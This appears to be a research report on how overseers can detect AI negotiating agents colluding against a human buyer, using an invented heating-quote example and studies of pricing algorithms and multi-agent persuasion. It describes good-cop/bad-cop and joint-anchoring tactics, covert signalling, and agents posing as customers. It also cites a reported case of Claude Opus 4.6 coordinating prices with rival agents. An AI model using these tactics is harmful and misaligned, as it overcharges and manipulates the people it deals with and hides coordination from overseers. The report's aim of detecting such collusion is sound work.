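# Detecting coordinated bargaining tactics among multiple AI agents facing humans

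## Several AI agents, one person, and what might link the agents

AI agents coordinate their bargaining when several of them negotiate with the same person and act in ways that depend on one another, so that the agents jointly gain and the person is left worse off. This dependence would not arise if each agent pursued its own goal independently. Economists and lawyers usually call such conduct collusion. An AI agent here means a program built around a large language model that repeatedly plans a step, takes it and observes the result.

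Companies already let such agents negotiate with people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents from Pactum that negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, and agents from HappyRobot that haggle over freight rates by phone and email. The suppliers are people, and most of the carriers are too, for now.

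A person who faces several agents at once sees only their offers and their words, so she has difficulty telling whether three agents that ask for similar prices are partners or rivals with similar costs. Whoever has to judge this, here called the overseer, may be a marketplace, a regulator, an auditor or the person's own representative. In Britain the regulator would be the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whose *AI and collusion* (2026) lists new forms of collusion among the risks of AI.

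### What a rival offer is worth to a buyer

This report uses an invented example throughout. A British homeowner wants a new heating system and asks three installers for offers through an online marketplace. Each installer leaves the bargaining to its own AI agent (A, B or C). The job costs each installer 6,000 pounds. The homeowner would pay at most 10,000 pounds, and the limits of the other homeowners the agents deal with vary around that figure. She does not know the installers' cost, and they do not know her limit.

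Her limit is her reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still accept a deal. An installer with nothing better to do that week has a reservation price of 6,000. Rowe's MIT teaching note, *More Terms in Negotiation*, places this point where a party's best alternative to an agreement becomes preferable to continuing to negotiate. Rowe calls the distance between the two parties' points the bargaining range. Here it runs from 6,000 to 10,000, so there are 4,000 pounds to divide. At a price of 7,000, the homeowner gains 3,000 and the installer 1,000; at 9,500, the homeowner gains 500 and the installer 3,500. Either price leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the range does not favour either side. If the homeowner's limit were 5,500, the range would be negative, and no tactic could produce a deal that both sides should want.

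The price within the range depends largely on each party's outside option, which is what that party can get if this negotiation fails. Suppose A offers 8,500 pounds and the offer stays open. The homeowner's reservation price with B for the same work then drops from 10,000 to 8,500, and the range shrinks from 4,000 pounds to 2,500. If B then offers 8,000, that becomes the most she will pay A. Each offer limits what the other installers can charge, and the price can keep falling until no installer is willing to go lower, at or above 6,000.

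*A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations* (Thomas and Wilson, 2000) summarises a 1984 model by the economists Shaked and Sutton, in which a buyer bargains with one seller at a time and can switch to another at some cost. Both sellers have the same cost, and everybody knows it. The buyer does better than she would with a single seller because her threat to leave is credible. As the cost of switching falls to zero, the price falls to what it would be in an auction between the two sellers.

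Thomas and Wilson then studied a looser kind of haggling, like that with building contractors and car dealers, using 64 students as subjects. A buyer to whom the good was worth 6 experimental dollars bargained with either two or four sellers, whose costs were drawn at random between 0 and 6. The buyer could talk to one seller while holding the others' offers, and could lie about those offers. The sellers could not check what the buyer said or talk to each other. Over the first twelve rounds of negotiation, the average price was 3.69 with two sellers and 1.88 with four. Lower costs, rather than competition, would explain only about 0.8 of this 1.81 gap, because the lowest of four such random costs averages 1.2 and the lowest of two averages 2. Sellers also repeatedly asked the experimenters to let them talk to the other sellers, although the instructions had expressly ruled it out.

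A second or third offer helps the buyer only if it comes from a rival. If A, B and C work together, the homeowner's outside option is whatever she has outside the group, perhaps keeping the old boiler another year. Three offers then protect her no better than one. They may even harm her, because she thinks she has compared prices and stops looking.

### Five explanations for similar offers

Suppose that all three agents ask for about 9,500 pounds and hardly move. At least five things could lie behind it.

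The agents may be independent, each serving its own installer. For example, each might open with a high price to leave room for haggling, though this homeowner doesn't haggle. Independent agents can still respond to each other. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tells companies that matching a competitor's price may be good business, so long as the decision is not based on any agreement or coordination. An agent that cuts its price by 200 pounds to beat a rival is responding to that rival, but in its own installer's interest and to the homeowner's benefit.

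Independent agents may also behave alike because they share a model, prompt, data source or cost. For example, all three agents might run on the same language model and turn the same description of the house into nearly the same quote. There is good evidence that shared models produce similar judgments, though it comes from forecasting, not bargaining. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If the errors of N forecasters correlate at ρ, together they are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. The measured correlation for agents on the same model was about 0.68, which gives 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. A market of all ten agents did no better than one agent alone.

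Agents from different makers may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. These figures do not apply directly to the heating job, where each agent also has its own instructions and its own installer's costs, which could make the offers differ. Still, they mean that an overseer should expect considerable similarity among agents that have no contact with one another.

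Tacit coordination links agents through observation. Each agent watches what the others do and responds, without exchanging messages or agreeing on anything. For example, agent B finds that whenever it undercuts agent A, A matches the cut on the next job, so B stops undercutting. The FTC's *Mini Roundtable on Oligopoly* (1999) describes the same logic among ordinary firms: each bases its price partly on how it expects its rivals to react, and this can be enough to raise prices above the competitive level. The US Supreme Court has called the practice "not in itself unlawful", as Hartline, Long and Zhang note in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024).

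Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point out that collusion is easier when a small set of parties meet repeatedly and can see each other's behaviour. The homeowner buys one heating system, but the three agents may meet over hundreds of homes, and B can learn from those repeated meetings that a price cut gains it nothing. For tacit coordination, the agents must also be able to see each other's offers. Some marketplaces make the offers visible, and on others the homeowner reveals them herself when she tells B what A has quoted. How readily language models coordinate in this way depends heavily on the set-up. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers that gave weight to future profits raised prices by 22 percent, while two short-sighted sellers raised them by almost nothing.

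Explicit agreement works through messages between the agents or between their owners. For example, A writes to B and C to propose that nobody go below 9,500. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a similar case that the evaluation company Andon Labs reported from its Vending-Bench test, in which models run simulated vending businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". Reid and colleagues also describe covert signals, which agents could hide in their choice of words or in the amount or timing of a bid.

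The last possibility is common control, where one owner runs several agents that appear to be separate parties. For example, the three installers might be trading names of a single company. The agents don't need to communicate, because the owner can write all three sets of instructions, and no agent has any reason to depart from the shared plan. Reid and colleagues treat this as a form of Sybil attack, a computer security term for one party posing as many. They see the danger mainly in open environments, where no central authority verifies who is behind an agent, and an agent can register under several names.

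Tacit coordination, explicit agreement and common control are all forms of coordination as defined at the outset, while independence and common cause are not. But common cause and coordination can be hard to separate. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on the same foundation model are more likely to settle on the same focal price without communicating, so a shared model may make tacit coordination easier. Shared software raises a similar problem. Three installers who happen to buy the same quoting program have a common cause. But if the vendor chose the program's settings because they keep all its customers' prices high together, the vendor has coordinated the installers, even if none of them ever asked how the program worked.

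### Why the offers alone seldom settle the matter

An overseer usually can't tell from the final prices alone what produced them, partly because rivals often have the same information. The FTC gives the example of wheat, which is the same from farm to farm, so prices rise and fall together and a drought raises all of them without any agreement. Petrol stations may raise prices by the same amount on the same day because crude oil has gone up. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher during the week and all charge more then. In the heating case, the shared information might come from the homeowner. If the marketplace's form asks for her budget and she types 10,000, three unconnected agents may all open a little below it.

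Hidden costs cause a deeper problem, because a high price may be competitive for a seller with high costs. In a small model from Hartline and colleagues' paper, for example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers are equally likely to value each seller's good at any amount between 0 and 1. The sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they compete, and about 0.60 and 0.66 if they collude.

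An overseer who sees the prices 0.60 and 0.66 and knows the demand, but not the costs, cannot tell from the prices whether the sellers are colluding. A seller acting alone chooses the price at which its margin equals its demand divided by the rate at which demand falls as the price rises. At the collusive prices, the lower-priced seller's demand is about 0.34 and falls one for one as its price rises, so a margin of 0.34 would be right for a cost of about 0.26. The same calculation gives a cost of about 0.38 for the higher-priced seller. Two honest rivals with these costs would therefore charge the same prices as two colluding sellers with lower costs. Hartline and colleagues accept this limit, and their definition of non-collusion allows a seller to act as though its costs were higher than they are.

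The reader knows that the heating job costs the installer 6,000 pounds because the example is invented. A marketplace that receives a quote of 9,500 pounds does not know the installer's true cost, and if that cost were 9,000 pounds, the quote would look modest.

An agent's refusal to lower its price is also weak evidence of coordination. Thomas and Wilson observe that a seller with low costs may stop offering discounts once its rivals have stopped, if the buyer has no better offer to report. It then keeps a comfortable margin without any understanding between the sellers. The buyer's satisfaction doesn't show whether the price was competitive either. A homeowner with a limit of 10,000 will be pleased to pay 7,500, but if independent agents would have come down to 6,500, she has paid a supracompetitive price, meaning one above the competitive benchmark (the offers to expect if every agent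 pursued its own interest independently).

Idowu and colleagues say the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents is distinguishing coordination from correlation. They add that in new uses of AI, nobody may yet know what competitive behaviour looks like, so an overseer may have no benchmark for comparison.

### Parallel and complementary conduct

Coordination does not always make offers similar. In parallel conduct, A, B and C all ask for the same high price of 9,500 and stay there. In complementary conduct, they play different roles. A curtly asks for 13,000, C asks for 12,500, and B, friendly and apologetic, offers 9,500. The homeowner pays 9,500 either way, but an overseer who looks only for offers that are too similar will mistake the second, widely spread group for healthy competition.

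In good-cop/bad-cop, a form of complementary conduct, one party is harsh and another mild so that the person accepts the mild one's offer more readily. Human sellers have long used a similar but cruder tactic. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) call it cover bidding or complementary bidding, and the CMA's *Construction firms fined nearly £60 million for breaking competition law* reports a large British case from 2023. Ten firms had colluded over 19 demolition contracts worth more than £150 million. In each rigged tender, at least one firm agreed to submit a bid "deliberately priced to lose", which made the tender look competitive.

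Some of the five explanations fit one pattern better than the other. A common cause tends to make agents alike, so it explains parallel offers well but a division of roles rather badly. Agents acting independently can produce either pattern. For example, an installer with a full order book may quote 13,000 because it would have to put off another customer, and its agent may be curt only because its prompt is badly written.

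Still, the harsh agent's price of 13,000 is odd, because it has almost no chance of winning a customer whose limit is near 10,000, and its installer gives up a job that would have been profitable at any price above 6,000. An installer with free time would want its agent to lower its price. If the agent does not, somebody may be making up the installer's lost profit. Five of the demolition firms took part in arrangements like this, in which the winner compensated the designated losers, in one instance with more than 500,000 pounds, and some firms hid the payments with false invoices. Installers could also take turns at winning. Under common control no payment is needed, because the harsh agent and the mild one earn for the same owner.

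## What good-cop/bad-cop and joint anchoring do to a person

A harsh agent that sells nothing helps its partners only if it makes the person more willing to accept the mild agent's offer. Experiments with people suggest that a harsh party can do this, at least when it comes before the mild one.

### The tactic step by step

In the heating case, agent A replies first. It asks for 13,000 pounds, calls the price firm and gives the homeowner one day to decide. She had guessed the work would cost about 8,000, and now she doubts she can afford it. Agent C then quotes 12,500 in much the same tone, which makes A's figure look like the going rate. Agent B replies last, expresses sympathy, says it has argued with its manager on her behalf, and offers 9,500. She compares this with 13,000 rather than with her own guess of 8,000, feels relieved and accepts. B's installer makes 3,500 pounds on a job that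 costs it 6,000.

The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Good Cop, Bad Cop Negotiation Strategy* describes a similar sequence between people. One of two managers makes an insulting offer, and the other nudges her to concede a little. The person across the table comes to see the friendlier manager as an ally and makes unplanned concessions. According to the article, this happens because people tend to like those who agree with them and seem similar to them, and a demanding partner strengthens this liking.

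Rafaeli and Sutton (1991), in *Emotional Contrast Strategies as Means of Social Influence*, studied such contrasts among criminal interrogators and bill collectors, and the Harvard Program on Negotiation lists four variants from their work. In the classic one, the harsh and the mild party deal with the target in turn, as A and B do above. They can also appear together and argue about how good a deal to offer. On a marketplace with a shared chat, for example, A might complain in front of the homeowner that B is ruining the trade by going as low as 9,500.

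One negotiator can also play both roles, switching from friendly to impatient or wavering over what to offer. Or a mild negotiator can warn of a harsh one who never appears. For example, B tells the homeowner that 9,500 is the best price she will get and that its manager will ask for more tomorrow. These two variants put pressure on the homeowner but need only one agent, so an overseer who finds B using them cannot tell from this whether B works with A and C.

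### What the experiments with people found

*Working Together but in Opposition* (Brodt and Tuchinsky, 2000) reports an experiment on the good-cop/bad-cop tactic. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's summary of the result, the tactic can be very effective at claiming value from the other side, but only if the bad cop goes before the good cop.

In a blog post that the Harvard Program on Negotiation quotes, Sutton attributes the power of good-cop/bad-cop to contrast. The good cop's rewards seem more attractive next to the bad cop's threats, which in turn seem worse next to the rewards. For a buyer deciding whether to accept an offer, this would mean that the bad cop makes refusing less attractive and the good cop makes accepting more attractive.

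Invented numbers for the heating case show how this could work. Suppose B's offer of 9,500 pounds lapses tonight. If the homeowner accepts, she gains 500 pounds, because her limit is 10,000. If she refuses, she has to look elsewhere, which takes time she values at 100 pounds. Before she hears from A and C, she sees an even chance of finding someone to do the work for 8,500, a gain of 1,500, and otherwise expects to go without. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 100 = 650 pounds, so she refuses. After A and C both quote above 12,000, she lowers the chance of finding a cheap installer to one in five. Refusing is now worth 0.2 × 1,500 − 100 = 200 pounds, so she accepts, as she would at any estimate below 40 percent.

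B's sympathy instead raises the value of accepting. If dealing with a pleasant installer is worth another 100 pounds to her, accepting is worth 600 pounds rather than 500, so the harsh agents don't have to make refusing look as bad to get her to accept.

The homeowner in this example is reasoning sensibly, because two high quotes from unconnected installers would be evidence that cheap installers are rare. Her only mistake is to believe that the quotes are unconnected. A defence that relies on teaching buyers to stay calm would therefore do nothing against this part of the tactic.

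A similar invented example gives a rough idea of how much the roles might be worth to a group of sellers. Suppose competition would have brought the price down to 7,000 pounds and the homeowner would certainly have bought, earning the installers 1,000 pounds between them. If they all hold out for 9,500 pounds and 60 percent of homeowners accept, they earn an average of 0.60 × 3,500 = 2,100 pounds per homeowner. If having the harsh agents go first raises acceptance to 80 percent, the average rises to 2,800 pounds. Of the 1,800-pound gain over competition, 1,100 comes from keeping the price high and 700 from dividing the roles, or 35 pounds for each percentage point of extra acceptance. People spending thousands of pounds of their own money may be hard to sway, in which case the roles add less.

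#### One negotiator, sudden changes and larger gains

In *Black-Hat/White-Hat Strategy in Bilateral Negotiation*, Hilty and Carnevale (1993) found that one negotiator can produce the effect alone, so the change from harsh to mild matters more than the number of people involved. A group of sellers may still have a practical reason to use two agents. If B opened at 13,000 and then dropped to 9,500, the homeowner would learn that B's first price was a bluff, and she might wait for another cut. When A makes the harsh offer, B can present 9,500 as its first and final price.

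Other research casts some doubt on how much the order matters. Dolinski and Nawrat (1998) took the idea for their field experiments from the police routine. In some of these, experimenters scared jaywalkers with a police whistle, or drivers with an advertisement that looked like a parking ticket. Kaczmarek and Steffens (2017), who set out to replicate the experiments in *Mindlessly Polite*, summarise the original results as showing that people became more compliant and thought less clearly after any sudden change of emotion, whether from negative to positive or the reverse.

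In Brodt and Tuchinsky's negotiation experiment, the tactic worked only when the bad cop went first. A mild agent followed by a harsh one could also work if the street-whistle finding carried over to bargaining, but hearing a whistle in the street is very different from getting a quote for a heating system. An overseer should expect the harsh agent to come first, but should not treat the reverse order as proof of innocence.

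*The Good-Cop and Bad-Cop Negotiation Approach* (2020), a laboratory experiment presented at Ohio State University, studied negotiations in which two teams could increase their total gain as well as divide it. When one team used the tactic, the total gain was larger, and that team took the larger share.

A person can receive a smaller share of the gains from a deal and still be better off. Suppose a homeowner is negotiating a heating contract that covers the installation date and the guarantee as well as the price. If bargaining over these terms raises the total gain from 4,000 to 5,000 pounds while her share falls from 50 to 45 percent, she gains 2,250 pounds instead of 2,000. Coordination, as defined at the outset, leaves the human worse off, so an overseer has to compare the amount she gained, not just her share of the total, with what she would have gained from independent agents.

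### How agents can set an anchor together

An anchor is a first figure that pulls later judgments and offers towards it. In a negotiation, the opening offer often serves as one. Anchoring and good-cop/bad-cop are separate effects, though A's 13,000 produces both. The good-cop/bad-cop contrast makes 9,500 feel small beside 13,000. Anchoring raises the homeowner's idea of what the work should cost, and it can do so even if A is polite.

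Part of this pull is ordinary learning from prices, and a simple formula shows why a second agent helps. Let E be the homeowner's own estimate before she sees any offer, M the average of the n quotes she then receives, and k the number of quotes that her own knowledge is worth to her. Her new estimate is

E + n / (n + k) × (M − E).

Suppose that E is 8,000 and k is 4. If she hears only A's quote of 13,000, her estimate rises by a fifth of the difference, to 9,000, and B's price of 9,500 still looks expensive. If C also quotes 12,500, the average of the two quotes is 12,750 and its weight is a third. Her estimate then rises to about 9,580, and B's price looks slightly cheap.

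The second harsh quote has this effect only because she counts it as separate evidence. If she knew that one owner had written both, she could count them as a single quote of 12,750, and her estimate would be 8,950. Appearing independent is therefore worth about 630 pounds to the sellers in this example. A buyer who knows the trade has a higher k, so her estimate moves less. The formula doesn't fully capture anchoring in the strict sense, because people can also give weight to figures that carry no information.

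Two or more agents could share the work in several ways:

- They can descend in steps, with A at 13,000, C at 12,500 and B at 9,500, so that each offer prepares the ground for the next.
- One agent can name a figure without offering it. A says that work like this "usually comes to twelve or thirteen thousand", declines the job, and leaves B to quote below the figure.
- All of them can open at 11,000 and come down to 9,500 one after another. The homeowner feels that she has won three concessions, although every agent has stopped where the group wanted it to.

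The last of these is parallel conduct, with no harsh agent in it. An overseer who looks only for a villain will miss it.

### Several artificial agents and one person

The experiments above used human negotiators, and people may not respond the same way to software. The closest evidence comes from studies that measure whether several artificial agents can change a person's opinion. None of these studies asked participants to agree on a price.

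In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. On a six-point scale, people who faced three opposing agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it.

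This result is less robust than it looks. The number of agents affected the shift in opinion on only one of the two topics. Five agents shifted opinion no more than three did, and not significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that some participants held more firmly to their views because five agents arguing in unison felt like a threat to their freedom to decide. When the agents agreed with participants, five agents left participants' views more extreme than three did, but not significantly more than one did.

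People reported more pressure to agree when they faced more agents. Only 3 percent of those who faced one agent said they felt any, compared with 12 percent for three agents and 20 percent for five. One participant said that hearing the agents agree "for a split second made me feel like an outsider". But participants did not report getting better information from several agents than from one. Song and colleagues suspect that people see AI agents as products of the same underlying system and so hear a second agent as repetition.

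If homeowners think this way about quotes, C's 12,500 will add little to A's 13,000, and the joint anchor will be weaker than the formula implies. On a marketplace, however, each agent carries a different installer's name, which may make the quotes seem independent again. Participants in Song and colleagues' experiment had no reason to think the agents worked for different firms.

All the agents in that study held the same view, so it is evidence about parallel conduct. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) came closer to a division of roles. In that study, 480 people chatted about healthy eating with an AI agent that tried to persuade them. For three quarters of them, a second agent called Yuu joined the chat as a fellow target of persuasion. Yuu expressed scepticism at first, then gave in at the third of five turns in two of the three versions and never gave in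 in the other. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

People's acceptance jumped at the turn in which Yuu gave in, but there was no such jump when Yuu held out. After a friendly chat, people who saw Yuu give in changed their attitude by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than people who saw Yuu hold out.

The effect is much smaller when the comparison is with a lone persuader. A Yuu that held out reduced the change by 0.36 points compared with no Yuu. This implies that a friendly Yuu that gave in beat the lone persuader by only about 0.27 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the friendly chat, a Yuu that gave in did slightly worse than no Yuu. The clearest finding is that a stubborn companion makes the persuader less effective, but it is uncertain whether a compliant one helps.

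The jump at the third turn also calls for some caution, because participants rated their acceptance after the chat, when they already knew how it had gone. Before the chat, they had also practised judging whether an agent had given in, which may have drawn their attention to that moment.

A group of selling agents could imitate this design in two ways. One agent could pose as another customer who hesitates and then buys from B, or A could first disparage B's offer and then admit that it is hard to beat. In either case, the homeowner sees someone change their mind in B's favor.

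An older experiment suggests that people may misjudge which approach moved them. In *Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018), 209 people watched short videos in which one or two animated characters recommended a film that the viewer had rated low. When there were two characters, either both addressed the viewer or one persuaded the other while the viewer looked on. Viewers said they were most persuaded when both characters spoke to them directly. But their ratings of the films rose most, by 0.60 points, when they watched one character persuade the other, compared with 0.41 when two characters addressed them and 0.29 when a single character did.

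The differences between these rises were not statistically significant, so they are only a hint. Still, an overseer who asks the homeowner which agent influenced her should not rely heavily on the answer, because she may remember B's kindness and forget the exchange between A and B that she only read.

Adding persuaders does not help a weak case. Kantharaju and colleagues cite Harkins and Petty's finding that three people persuaded listeners better than one when each had a strong argument, but worse when the arguments were weak. Sasaki and Inaba cite a study in which additional persuaders made people feel alienated and less willing to agree. Three agents that all push an obviously bad price may make the homeowner leave the marketplace. A group of sellers therefore has a reason to divide the roles, so that only the mild agent has to remain likeable.

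### The traces the tactic should leave

If a group uses good-cop/bad-cop because it works as described above, its records should show four signs: the harsh agent goes first, the agents differ markedly, the harsh agent hands over to the mild one, and people seldom accept the harsh offer. Not every variant produces all four signs.

| Variant | Order | Contrast | Handover | Harsh offer that seldom sells |
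|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in turn | Harsh agent first | Between agents | Harsh agent withdraws or points to the mild one | Yes |
| Agents at the same time | No fixed order | Between agents | Harsh agent gives way in front of the person | Yes |
| One agent in both roles | Harsh phase usually first | Within one conversation | None | No, because the agent itself replaces the offer |
| Warning about an absent harsh party | None | Only in the mild agent's words | None | No, because nobody makes the offer |

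Each trace also has an innocent explanation.

In a good-cop/bad-cop routine, the harsh agent should come first, because Brodt and Tuchinsky found the tactic effective only in that order. But a buyer's own search can produce the same pattern. A homeowner who asks one installer after another and stops at the first acceptable offer will always meet the unacceptable ones earlier. The pattern can also arise by chance, since if three agents reply in random order, the mildest comes last one time in three. Harsh offers may also arrive sooner because an agent can send a high standard quote at once, while a lower one may require it to study the house. The order is stronger evidence of coordination when the agents choose when to make their offers, and when the mildest agent repeatedly waits until the others have replied.

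If two agents are playing good cop and bad cop, they should differ sharply in tone and price, and the mild agent's price should be just below the most the person would pay. B's offer of 9,500 pounds fits this well. B's manner is generous, but its price leaves the homeowner 500 of the 4,000 pounds that she and the installer could divide. The agents may also differ for innocent reasons. A may sell better equipment with a longer guarantee, or its owner may have asked for a brisk style. B may have arrived at 9,500 because the homeowner told it her budget. The Harvard Program on Negotiation warns that two human negotiators may only be showing their true personalities, and that an open accusation could offend them.

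If two agents are playing good cop and bad cop, the harsh one (A) should give way to the mild one (B) at a convenient moment. A might fall silent when B makes its offer, recommend B, or concede that B's price is hard to match. B might also refer to A's quote before the homeowner has mentioned it. Yet fully booked tradespeople do recommend each other, sometimes for a disclosed referral fee, and an agent may fall silent because the marketplace closes other conversations once a buyer shows interest in an offer. B's knowledge of A's quote is weak evidence of coordination if the marketplace displays all quotes. It is much stronger evidence if quotes are private and the homeowner has not shared them, although a leak or a shared data supplier could still explain it.

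The harsh agent's offer serves its purpose when the person rejects it, so the agent has no need to make it acceptable. If A is playing this role, it should keep quoting far above what most homeowners will pay, even after many of them refuse. A single unsold quote does not show coordination, because when three sellers compete for one buyer, two of them lose. A may also quote high because the installer is fully booked, or because it sells expensive systems to the few customers who want them. If a job costs 6,000 pounds, one sale at 13,000 brings in 7,000 pounds of profit, so a seller can tolerate many refusals.

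## When pricing algorithms and language models coordinate on prices

Any sign of good-cop/bad-cop tactics can have an innocent explanation, so the weight an overseer gives it should depend partly on how often AI agents coordinate at all. Real markets don't yet provide enough data to estimate this because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes, companies only recently began using language models to set prices, and little public data exists. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where programs post prices and a formula determines how much buyers purchase. Nobody haggles in these markets, so they show how readily agents keep prices high but not how they would treat a homeowner.

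### How a high price can last without messages

Tacit coordination among A, B and C would depend on what economists call a reward-and-punishment strategy, in which sellers reward a rival's high price by keeping their own prices high and punish a price cut by cutting theirs too.

A short calculation shows when undercutting does not pay. Suppose all three agents quote 9,500 pounds to every homeowner and can see one another's quotes. As in the earlier example, 60 percent of homeowners accept, so the three installers earn an average of 2,100 pounds per homeowner, or 700 each. If B quotes 9,400, it is sure to be the cheapest and expects to earn 0.60 × 3,400 = 2,040 pounds from the next homeowner. A and C then start to compete, the price falls to 7,000 for good, every homeowner buys, and each installer earns an average of 333 pounds. Let δ be the weight that B gives to profit from the next homeowner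 compared with profit from this one. Holding the price is worth 700 / (1 − δ) to B, and undercutting is worth 2,040 + 333δ / (1 − δ). Undercutting therefore does not pay if

δ ≥ (2,040 − 700) / (2,040 − 333) ≈ 0.79.

B should give next week's profit nearly full weight if it meets the same rivals every week, and the high price can then last. If B never expects to meet them again, δ is zero and B should undercut.

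The threshold rises with the number of sellers because each one's share of the high-price profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.64 for two installers and 0.88 for five.

The threat also works only if the rivals notice the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* adds this to the standard model by letting ρ be the chance that they do. In the heating case, the condition becomes

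δ ≥ 1,340 / (1,340 + 367ρ),

where 1,340 is B's immediate gain from undercutting and 367 is what it loses on each later job once the others punish it. If A and C notice half of all cuts, the threshold rises to 0.88. If they notice one in ten, it rises to 0.97. A marketplace that keeps quotes private therefore makes secret price cuts more attractive.

This calculation shows that a high price can last, but not that agents will arrive at one. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory of repeated games allows many outcomes, from competitive to monopoly prices, and does not predict which one a particular program will reach, so only experiments can show that.

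### Q-learning sellers and German petrol stations

The modern debate began with a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from its own profits. The program keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a situation (here, the prices in the last round) and a price it could charge now. The entry estimates what that price will earn, now and later. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

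new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the new situation),

where α sets how fast it learns. It usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes tries one at random, and it does so less and less as time goes on.

According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the pricing programs reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to coordinate. When one seller cut its price, the other punished the cut, and then both returned to the high price, as the theory of reward and punishment predicts.

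The finding still proves that simple programs can learn such strategies, but it provides little evidence of how often they would do so in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that these programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* followed Calvano and colleagues' procedure, which ends training only when the best price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Installers who together quote for ten homes a week would need about 190 years to complete that many rounds.

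Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied real sellers, examining how margins at German petrol stations changed when the stations adopted pricing software. According to Lee's summary, margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. This suggests that the way the two programs responded to each other raised the margins. If the software had only helped a station follow demand more closely, a single adopter should have gained as well.

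However, it does not show what the programs did. Two stations using one vendor's software with the same settings could produce the same pattern even if neither program had learned to punish the other. Prices can also rise without two programs. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology. Rivals have little reason to cut prices if a seller can match any cut within minutes.

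### Is a learned high price coordination?

Some economists doubt that high prices among learning programs reflect any strategy. According to Lee's summary, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) and Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that outcomes can look collusive because the programs explore too little.

The heating case shows how this could happen. Early on, B tries 8,500 pounds a few times while A and C are still quoting at random, often below that. B wins few jobs, so its table records 8,500 as a poor price. Later A and C settle at 9,500, so B could win every job by quoting 8,500. But by then B rarely experiments, so it never corrects that record. The price stays high without any agent threatening another.

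The two accounts predict different results if B cuts its price. If the sellers are coordinating, B's rivals respond and the cut is unprofitable. If B has simply failed to explore, its rivals carry on as before and B earns more. The punishments in Calvano and colleagues' simulation favour the strategic account, but the result does not hold for every learning program. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found that whether prices end up competitive depends heavily on the program's design, particularly on whether it also learns from what other prices would have earned.

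In a broader comparison, Bichler and colleagues paired seven common learning methods with one another and with themselves, in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended at or near the competitive price. The clearest exception was a method called UCB, which kept prices near the permitted maximum when it played against itself. This result supports the sceptics, because UCB learns only from its own profits and ignores the rival's price, so it cannot punish a rival specifically for undercutting it.

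The dispute is partly about definitions. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning programs produce without human design. This report's opening definition of coordination is narrower. A homeowner pays too much whether or not the agents are coordinating. But if an overseer finds that B has never tried a lower price, the problem is B's poor design rather than coordination with A and C.

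### Language models start high without training

A language model needs no training period in the market because the text it was trained on already covers prices and competition. Fish and colleagues had two agents based on GPT-4 sell similar products over 300 rounds. Each round, an agent received its costs, both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, and its own earlier plans. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and it could not send messages. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the price that would maximise joint profit was 1.92.

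Fish and colleagues told all the agents to maximise long-run profit and varied only the sentences that followed. One version asked the agent to explore strategies but to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Agents with the second wording charged about 1.69 on average, 15 percent above the competitive level. Those with the first charged substantially more, sometimes above 1.92, and earned close to a monopolist's profit. They also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more, so the reminder about low prices in the second wording added no knowledge.

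An installer could write either wording without thinking of coordination. The finding also holds for newer models. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report an average price of 1.79, or 22 percent above the benchmark, across 21 runs with GPT-5.2 and the first wording. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found an effect in the same direction, though at lower prices. There, 76 percent of runs with the first wording ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 percent with the second.

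#### Fear of a price war

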